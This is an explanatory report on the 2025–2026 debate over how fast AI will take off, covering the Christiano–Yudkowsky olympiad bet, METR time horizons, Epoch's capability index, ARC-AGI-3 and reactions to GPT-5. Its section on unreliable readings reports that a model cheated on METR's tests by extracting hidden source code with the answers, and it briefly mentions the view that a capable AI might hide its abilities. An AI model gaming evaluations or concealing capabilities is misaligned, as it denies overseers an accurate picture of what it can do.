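Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* when he would concede the bet. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. The system had to finish each day's paper within four and a half hours, and the company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. His main worry had been that a specialised theorem prover would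 win gold in an easy year. The market's probability of gold was about 45% around this time.

That July, OpenAI said that an experimental reasoning model had solved the first five olympiad problems under contest conditions, without tools or internet access. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of its Gemini model. Both scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs for the company, while IMO coordinators marked Google's. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that the company had used general-purpose methods rather than ones designed for the olympiad. Google had given its model some general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems.

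The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with each other or with students' results, because they depend on the test conditions. Students who miss bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold if they had several days, worked as a team or submitted only their best attempts. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. These doubts apply more to OpenAI, which marked its own answers, than to Google. Google's result would have been enough by itself to meet Christiano's terms.

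Others thought the gold was less impressive than it sounded because the problems were easy. According to commenters in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, 2025 was the first contest in 20 years with five problems at or below 25 on an informal difficulty scale, and Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 that May. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes the same point and adds that failure on the "brutal" sixth problem rules out only extremely rapid progress. The easy problems don't weaken Yudkowsky's win, because Christiano's 8% forecast had allowed for an easy year, but they are a good reason to draw only modest conclusions from the win.

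### Who conceded what

Christiano conceded, and according to a later comment under his original post, the prediction market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither company's model solved it. Christiano was right about that problem, having given an AI a 4% chance of solving it. But their bet was about gold, and Yudkowsky had given no probability for the hardest problem, so nobody can say how much credit Christiano deserves for that forecast.

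A search found no statement by Yudkowsky on how he scored the bet, and none by either man on its implications, so it is unclear whether Christiano changed his mind as he had promised. His promised change on transformative AI may have been out of date by then. Mowshowitz remarked that many people had already gone far beyond 40% by 2040, and some now gave 40% for dates like 2029.

### Whether the bet was about takeoff

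The bet was about a timeline, so Yudkowsky could win it through smooth but steep progress as well as through a jump. According to Mowshowitz's post, the median public forecast for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Most of that correction came before anyone had heard of reasoning models, and the medal only completed it. Wei had predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would get 30% on MATH, a much easier set of contest problems, and had thought everyone else too optimistic.

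Wei also described the result as one step in a series. He estimated that the best human solvers need about 0.1 minutes for a simple word problem, 1 minute for a problem from the MATH set, 10 for one from the AIME and 100 for one from the olympiad. Models had progressed through these tests in that order. The steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, which fits the gradual view, although Wei chose the four tests afterwards.

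Christiano linked gold to hard takeoff because he thought it would show that progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on the slow, smooth growth of models. If a small team could win gold by working on a neglected field, other neglected fields might hold similar surprises. A victory by AlphaProof would have fit that description. OpenAI's Noam Brown gave this reading some support when he said that Wei had taken up a research idea "few believed in".

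The systems that won gold were language models from the most crowded and best-funded part of the industry, and two rivals reached the same score at the same contest by somewhat different methods. This is closer to how Christiano expected important technologies to develop than to the breakthrough he had feared. His factor of 2.3 in favour of hard takeoff therefore looks too large for this result, and a factor near 1 seems fairer. His factor of 2 for shorter timelines is better justified, since a general model's success is stronger evidence about future AI than a specialised prover's would have been.

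One reader commented on the original post that by the time the bet ended they had lost track of which views had produced the disagreement. The reader suggested that people had come to treat slow timelines and smooth takeoff as one position because Christiano held both. The outcome of the bet counted against his view on timelines.

### Altman on takeoff in 2025

In the spring of 2023, Sam Altman told a reporter to expect a "very slow takeoff". On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release of R1, someone asked him about recursive self-improvement during a question session on Reddit. The headset maker VIVE quotes him on its blog as replying that he now found a fast takeoff "more plausible" than he had about two years earlier. He added that it was probably time to write something about this.

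Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA* calls this a notable shift. That is fair, but the size of the shift is unclear because Altman gave no probability for either date. He also gave no reason for the change. Reasoning models are an obvious possible reason, because OpenAI had just seen how much a new kind of training could improve a model. In *Three Observations*, an essay published the following month, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which is the premise of the argument that expensive reasoning slows takeoff. He also wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, which is the main reason to doubt that argument's conclusion.

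Altman returned to the subject on 10 June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He adds that so far it is much less weird than it seems it should be. The singularity is the time when technology outruns human ability. According to Fortune (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the word in a 2005 book, where he expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

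Altman expected AI systems to start producing new insights in 2026 and thought robots might start doing useful work in the physical world in 2027. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement and reported that some scientists already considered themselves two or three times as productive as before. He thought progress would become much faster once robots could run mines and factories and build more robots. Yet he also called the whole process one smooth curve that always looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back.

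The two statements are compatible, because the January remark was about speed and the June essay was mostly about smoothness. But the word "gentle" suggests that people will have time to adapt, which smooth progress does not guarantee. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views but objected that Altman was trying to convince people everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

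A friendlier critique doubted Altman's dates. The newsletter essay *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), written for readers who want faster growth, treats his piece partly as an answer to Amodei's warnings about mass unemployment. It is sympathetic to the idea of a gentle transition, since important technologies usually take a long time to raise productivity. But it finds signs of a rapid takeoff only in chief executives' statements and the money flowing into the industry, not in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. Those data could not refute a claim that a takeoff in capabilities had started, since Davidson's estimates had the economy lagging years behind. Altman did not say whether he meant a takeoff in capabilities or in the economy.

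## Task horizons and capability indexes, 2025–2026

Altman described AI progress as one smooth curve but did not say what the curve measures. Three months before his essay, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had proposed a measure that people outside the field can understand. It rates a model by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In arguments about takeoff, people who expect steady progress and people who expect an explosion soon routinely cited METR's chart of these time horizons.

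### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files contains system commands, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data between formats takes about an hour, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

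Professionals with an average of five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each model then tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits this formula to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

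Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *h* and *β* are fitted to the model. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task of length *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than *h*, and a factor of five corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that *β*, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 88% of six-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

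The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In the 2025 results, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon but barely changes the rate. They noted that o3 was above the trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up.

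### Doubling every seven months or every three

METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026, using 228 tasks. It had more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year:

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
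| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the speed-up in the right-hand column comes from the change of tasks. On the revised set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The acceleration also appears on the original tasks, so it is probably real, but the 89-day figure is less certain than it looks.

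The assumed doubling time changes the projected date of a one-month horizon by more than two years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of one hour in the revised table. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes log₂ 167, or 7.4, doublings. That would take 4.2 years at 207 days per doubling, until spring 2029, or 1.8 years at 89 days, until December 2026. Kwa and colleagues chose a month because new employees start to be useful after about that long, and because an AI that could do a month's work might be able to write large applications or make scientific discoveries.

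Results from 2026 are closer to the faster trend. The slower trend would have given a horizon of about 3 hours by February 2026, and the faster one about 15. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which lies entirely above the slower trend.

The result surprised Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She had started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate only a little in case the recent acceleration was real.

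### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve of success rates crosses 50%. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, that crossing lies beyond the data, and small changes to the analysis can move it a long way. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

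In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the regularisation that keeps its fitted curves from becoming extreme. The correction cut horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

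Going from 16 hours to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, nearly half of the 7.4 in the calculation above. The original chart therefore cannot confirm or refute the forecast that an AI would reach a one-month horizon in December 2026.

METR has since changed what it tests. In September METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their difficulty, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. In November a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but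 that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. Models also designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

### A straight line or a steepening one

A constant doubling time appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which makes it easy to extend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's line to find when task horizons would reach a working day, week, month and year, leaving out models above 16 hours. It presents the dates as what follows if the trend continues, not as a forecast of when AI will replace products. People who expect gradual progress can cite the same line as evidence that AI capabilities have not appeared suddenly.

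The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, uses the same task-horizon scale to reach a takeoff within a few years. It models a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A reasonable argument for such a trend, made by Kwa and colleagues, is that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time would never reach. They also expected that AI's contribution to AI research would more likely speed up the trend than slow it.

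The two shapes can look alike for some time. Suppose both start with a one-hour horizon and a doubling time of 207 days, but each doubling on the steepening line takes 10% less time than the last.

| Years from the start | Horizon with constant doubling | Horizon with doublings that shorten by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 2 | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| 3 | 39 hours | 142 hours |
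| 4 | 133 hours | about 3,100 hours |

On the steepening line, the doubling times add up to 2,070 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than six years. After one year, though, the lines differ by only 6%. That difference would be too small to detect, since the revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

METR compared growth curves on task-horizon data up to March 2025. A constant doubling time fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. This is some evidence against a doubling time that shrinks quickly, but the comparison would have missed a slow decline. The shorter doubling time since 2024 doesn't show that it is still shrinking, because over two years a single change of pace would look much the same as a trend that keeps steepening.

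*AI 2027* made forecasts that readers could check. It projected a steepening trend, with the 80% horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the *AI 2027* model and doubted that anything eight times better would appear that year. Another commenter pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, was 75%, while the scenario had forecast 85% by the end of the month.

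Claude Mythos Preview reached the 4-hour mark a few months later, in early 2026, according to the writer Ramez Naam's critique *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the scenario seems to have been wrong by months on this measure. Anyone who dropped the scenario altogether in August 2025 overreacted. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo now thinks the intelligence explosion will come in 2027 "after all".

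Neither line contains a jump. *AI 2027* describes a smooth but very short takeoff, which is consistent with every point on METR's chart so far. The chart is a worse test of Yudkowsky's view, since he thought a sufficiently capable AI might hide its abilities. It is modest evidence against the version of his view in which the decisive system comes from outside the main trend, because each of the leading models on the chart has come from a large company and fallen within a few months of the trend.

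### What half the time is worth

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about language models, objected to the 50% success threshold. He argued that few people would rely on a tool that fails half the time, so a horizon of several hours overstates what a model can do.

METR's own figures support him on the size of the horizon. But the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so the choice of success rate hardly affects the trend. A model with a 50% success rate also rarely has an even chance on each task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks. Of those that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

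High reliability is harder to judge. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple rule in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. Under this rule, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, while METR's formula with a *β* of 0.86 makes it about 200 times shorter. For a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would be roughly ten minutes by Ord's rule and less than four by METR's formula.

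If horizons at every level of reliability double at the same rate, requiring higher reliability only delays when models reach a given horizon. Requiring 80% instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, which is about 16 months at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. Requiring 99%, on METR's formula, adds nearly eight doublings, or between two and four and a half years. Marcus's objection is therefore a reason to expect longer timelines, but it has little bearing on whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden.

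The kind of task may affect measured time horizons more than the required success rate does. Ord notes that all of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Naam compared the benchmarks with the work that companies actually give their agents. He estimates that agents can complete real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

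Much of that gap arises because METR's timings come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the software. Dividing 33 by those numbers leaves a gap of about two to seven times.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With *β* still at 0.86, METR's formula implies that the horizon doubled every 100 to 120 days, which is close to the benchmark trend. Both findings could be right if an agent's success now depends less on how long a task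 is and more on what kind it is. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models. Staff may also be giving agents different work than before, since they can hand over new tasks as models improve.

By November 2026, the two sides were citing different charts. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania, who regards AI as a normal technology, describes an opponent who cited METR's horizons and a capability index as evidence of very short timelines. Hanania answered with one of Naam's charts.

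### Epoch's index and ARC-AGI-3

The index in that exchange was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's method resembles METR's, but it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores instead of from how long people take. This lets Epoch compare two models tested on mostly different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on both sets.

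*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rate has hardly changed since then. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, these rates imply a doubling every 110 to 130 days, so the index and the horizon roughly agree, though both are based partly on the same models.

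The steady pace holds for publicly available models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it no longer holds when the companies' unreleased models are included. He bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Scores on individual benchmarks can jump while the index rises at its normal pace. In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles on which o3 had done well. It puts a system into an unfamiliar environment, like a simple video game without instructions, and measures how efficiently it learns what to do. People can solve every environment. The best AI scored 0.5% in the spring, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called Astra a "meaningful step change", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've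 entered the AGI era*. The index rose by about seven or eight points over the same six months.

The two results are easier to reconcile on a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. In formulas like METR's, log-odds rise steadily when ability does.

| When | Best model tested | ARC-AGI-3 score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
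| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

A straight line from the first log-odds value to the last predicts a score of about 30% in late July, which is what Claude Opus 5 got. The rise from almost nothing to nearly two thirds therefore fits steady growth on a test whose tasks are all of similar difficulty. But three points from two companies can't establish that the growth was steady, and in March nobody could have known how steep the line would be. A forecaster who watched only the index would not have predicted this result.

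The software around a model can matter nearly as much as the model. ARC Prize measured Astra's 62.7% with its standard setup, which treats all companies' models alike. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a setup that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers. The 37-point difference is more than half of what the best models had gained in six months.

Like the jumps in single skills reported in 2022, a leap on one new test is little evidence for either gradual or sudden takeoff. The index's steadiness is better evidence, because a jump in general ability would have shown up across many benchmarks at once, and none has since 2024. But an average can hide a jump in one ability, and the index cannot register an ability that none of its benchmarks test. On METR's new tasks, models are weakest at the judgment needed to choose a research direction, which is hard to turn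 into a benchmark. If that ability arrived abruptly, the index might hardly move while AI research sped up a great deal.

A steady rise in the index is compatible with a fast takeoff. If the index rises 14 points a year and the 80% time horizon doubles every five points, the horizon would grow from 4 hours in early 2026 to a working month in about two years.

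## Summer 2025: GPT-5, claims that sudden takeoff was refuted, and Yudkowsky's admission

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. METR put its time horizon at a little over two hours, in line with the trend, but many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and considered GPT-5 a modest improvement. Over the next month or so, one White House adviser said that people who feared a rapid takeoff had been wrong, and another said the idea of imminent AGI had been all but disproved. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, admitted that he had underestimated a distance on his best-known chart.

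### Sacks's case

Two days after the release, David Sacks, an investor and podcast host who was then advising the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post.

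He thought the opposite was happening. The leading models had similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking one another with each new version, which he said should be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. Models were also specialising in areas such as coding, maths or personality, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.

Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks". Five big American companies were competing hard, and no company or government controlled the technology alone. Open models offered 80–90% of the ability for 10–20% of the cost, and start-ups would have plenty of specialised products to build. People would still have to set the goals, supply the context and check the output, so he thought predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI itself. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many partnerships of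 people and AI instead of one dominant AGI.

Sacks acknowledged that the race could change, and that a few companies might still come to dominate once the investment boom ended. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* cautioned that search looked like a settled industry in the early days of the internet until Google took it over. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2021, that decisive inventions tend to come from outside the crowded part of a field. If he is right, a close race among today's leaders is weak evidence about who will build the decisive system.

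According to Axios, Sacks added an apology after Elon Musk replied to him, but he seems to have been apologizing for the length of his 600-word post. A search found no later statement withdrawing the claim. Weeks later, Zvi Mowshowitz was still complaining that Sacks and others often described all the companies' models as about the same.

### What the absence of a runaway leader shows

Sacks had the basic facts right. Mowshowitz, who rejected most of his conclusions, agreed that the competition was closer than expected, although he counted three major companies rather than Sacks's five.

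The logic also holds, but only for a limited conclusion. If a company had achieved a rapid takeoff, its rivals could not have kept overtaking it. Companies did keep overtaking one another, so none of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. But hardly anyone had predicted one by August 2025. Yudkowsky had said in 2023 that FOOM would begin once AIs were better than people at building AI, and *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, set it in 2027. Before AIs reach that point, people who expect a sudden takeoff can expect the same close race as everyone else, so seeing one has a likelihood ratio near 1.

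The evidence counts for more against somebody who thought a takeoff could start at any moment. Suppose this person was undecided between the two views when GPT-4 came out and believed that, if the sudden view was true, takeoff had a fixed chance of starting each year. About 2.4 years passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (the yearly chances here are invented):

| Yearly chance of takeoff on the sudden view | Chance of none in 2.4 years | Likelihood ratio (gradual to sudden) | Belief in the sudden view afterwards |
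|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 1.02 | 49% |
| 10% | 78% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 30% | 42% | 2.4 | 30% |

Even the last row, which describes somebody who thought a takeoff within two years of GPT-4 was more likely than not, falls well short of a refutation. Mowshowitz wrote that approximately nobody's median estimate for AGI had been 2025 or earlier, so most people who feared a sudden takeoff belong near the top of the table.

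A close race is better evidence about whether one project could pull far ahead. Like DeepSeek's R1, it suggests that leads are short, as Christiano had expected in a crowded field. But a short lead can become a long one if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader's AI makes its research go ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the speed-up is only twofold, the leader has made six months of progress and the race is still close. Whether Sacks was right to be reassured by the clustering therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research, which benchmark scores in August 2025 could not show.

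His point about specialisation is the weakest of the three. The leading companies were all selling general-purpose models with similar designs and training, and the differences he listed are small compared with the many separate specialised systems Hanson expected in 2008. One defender of Yudkowsky argued a few weeks later that Hanson would have been quite surprised by how similar and unspecialised the models of 2025 were.

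Sacks also inferred safety from competition between AI companies, as accelerationists usually do. But Christiano's camp had always predicted many rival companies and considers them one of the dangers. At most, Sacks had evidence against one frightening scenario, and he treated it as an answer to all of them.

Tyler Cowen, the economist who co-writes Marginal Revolution, endorsed Sacks's post in his headline but claimed less in his own words. He was "quite pleased with GPT-5" but did not think it showed that the more extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian, were correct, "quite the contrary". He also found the replies to Sacks rather unconvincing. The table supports Cowen's claim about the direction of the evidence, though most people should have changed their views only slightly.

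### Krishnan, Marcus and the name GPT-5

Sriram Krishnan, who also advised the White House on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". His claim was about when AGI would arrive, while Sacks's was about how takeoff would unfold. GPT-5 was used as evidence for both.

Gary Marcus made an argument similar to Krishnan's in a *New York Times* essay. He wrote that GPT-5 was supposed to be the culmination of billions of dollars and nearly three years of work, but within hours critics had found that it failed simple maths questions and gave absurd answers to old riddles. He concluded that making models bigger was yielding less progress than before and that AGI by 2027 now seemed unlikely.

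Mowshowitz answered both men at the start of September. He compared Krishnan to someone who heard in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war was growing, then declared in 1911 that the danger had passed because no war had come. The comparison is fair only if the warning allowed for five uneventful years, as most warnings about AGI did. Mowshowitz accepted that Krishnan would be reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. He objected to people using the same word to make policy as if AGI were decades away.

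He also argued that GPT-5 was the wrong model to judge by. OpenAI had built it to be cheap to run and it was not much larger than its predecessors, so it was not evidence of what a much larger model would do. A commentator who goes by Prinz pointed out that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3 four months earlier, or to the experimental model that won gold at the mathematics olympiad, perhaps four months later. The headlines would have been quite different in either case, even though the technology was the same.

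Frequent releases made GPT-5 look like a smaller step. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the most notable being GPT-3.5. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, users got GPT-4o, o1 and o3 from OpenAI alone, as well as strong models from Anthropic and Google. The two gaps were of similar length, and Mowshowitz thought the gains across them were similarly dramatic. Someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have seen a leap, but someone who had used every model in between saw a small step from o3. ChatGPT had the opposite effect in 2022, when a long gap between releases made steady progress look sudden.

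Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought that OpenAI had overhyped a reasonable improvement that was basically on trend, and that nobody should change their mind much. He added that the trend was "pretty nuts" and that the world would be radically transformed if it continued.

Some optimistic forecasts did fail that summer, as Mowshowitz acknowledged. In March 2025 Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. By September Mowshowitz put the share at about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that companies actually used. He thought people should therefore give less weight to Anthropic's projections, mainly those about how fast companies adopt AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was still saying that a very powerful AI could probably be built by the end of 2026, but Mowshowitz did not expect this.

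The disagreement over dates was also narrower than it sounded. Marcus clarified that he expected AGI in roughly eight to fifteen years, and Mowshowitz pointed out that few readers of the essay would have guessed Marcus thought it was so close. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control, thought that moving the median from six years to fifteen should change surprisingly little about what people do. He cared more about changes in the chance of fully automated AI research within three years, say from 20% to 50%. He also thought takeoff speed was much more important to argue about than timelines. One release that stayed on trend is slight evidence that progress is smooth, but hardly any evidence about how fast progress would be once AI did most of the research.

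### AI as a normal technology

Other gradualists made a case that did not depend on GPT-5. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished three stages that move at different speeds: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and their adoption by people and firms. They argued that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over a similar period.

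They also doubted that intelligence is a single quantity on which AI could quickly surpass people. They preferred to ask how much power a system has to change its surroundings, and they pointed out that people have always used tools to increase their own power. If they are right, a chart that places a mouse, a fool and a genius on one line is misleading.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals and banks. It is much weaker for the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for regulators or sceptical customers. Yudkowsky's scenario needs only those few firms to adopt AI quickly, and Davidson's estimates had already allowed for both fast and slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research also depends on slow and costly real-world experiments. Such experiments may well limit how fast AI can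 improve itself, but the slow adoption of electricity is not evidence that they do.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who later led AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He thought AI agents lacked too many basic abilities, such as learning continually from their work. He also expected economic growth to stay at its usual rate of about 2% a year, since computers and smartphones had caused no visible jump in output either. Patel objected that AGI would replace labour itself, which no earlier tool had done. Karpathy replied that this assumed a sudden jump for which he could find no precedent.

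Yudkowsky had also expected growth to stay on trend until the end, so a flat growth rate cannot settle the disagreement between the two men, though it would count against Christiano.

### A chart with Einstein near the left-hand end

Yudkowsky's chart comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay he published on 23 May 2008, according to *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*. He first drew intelligence as people see it in daily life, on a line from the village idiot to Einstein. He then drew the line he thought people needed for talking about AI. On it, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right.

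Yudkowsky argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that Einstein perhaps had some minor genetic "engine tweaks". Both men differ far more in design from a chimpanzee than from each other, and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. When he showed the chart at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that Einstein should be way off on the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that part of the line for things like a Jupiter-sized computer.

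Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, had given the biological argument behind this. Suppose an organ depends on ten genes that people inherit independently, and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, has all ten and a working organ. Evolution cannot build complicated machinery from parts that most individuals lack, so such machinery must be nearly universal in a species, and individuals differ only in small adjustments to it. He compared the differences that IQ tests measure to millimetres of height among giants, and wrote that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot" on the way from amoeba to human.

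The essay compares designs and makes no claim about time, so one can accept it all without expecting AI to pass through the human range quickly. Many readers drew that conclusion anyway. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) presents the chart as Yudkowsky's claim about the path AI progress would follow. On this reading, forecasters are mistaken to expect AI to take as long to get from an ordinary person to Einstein as from a mouse to a chimpanzee.

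AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out the inference in full and calls it wrong, while agreeing that human brains are very similar. The argument is that all humans have basically the same design, so the band of human ability must be narrow, and AI "will probably cross this band of human capability in a blink" rather than spend years as an employable but limited worker.

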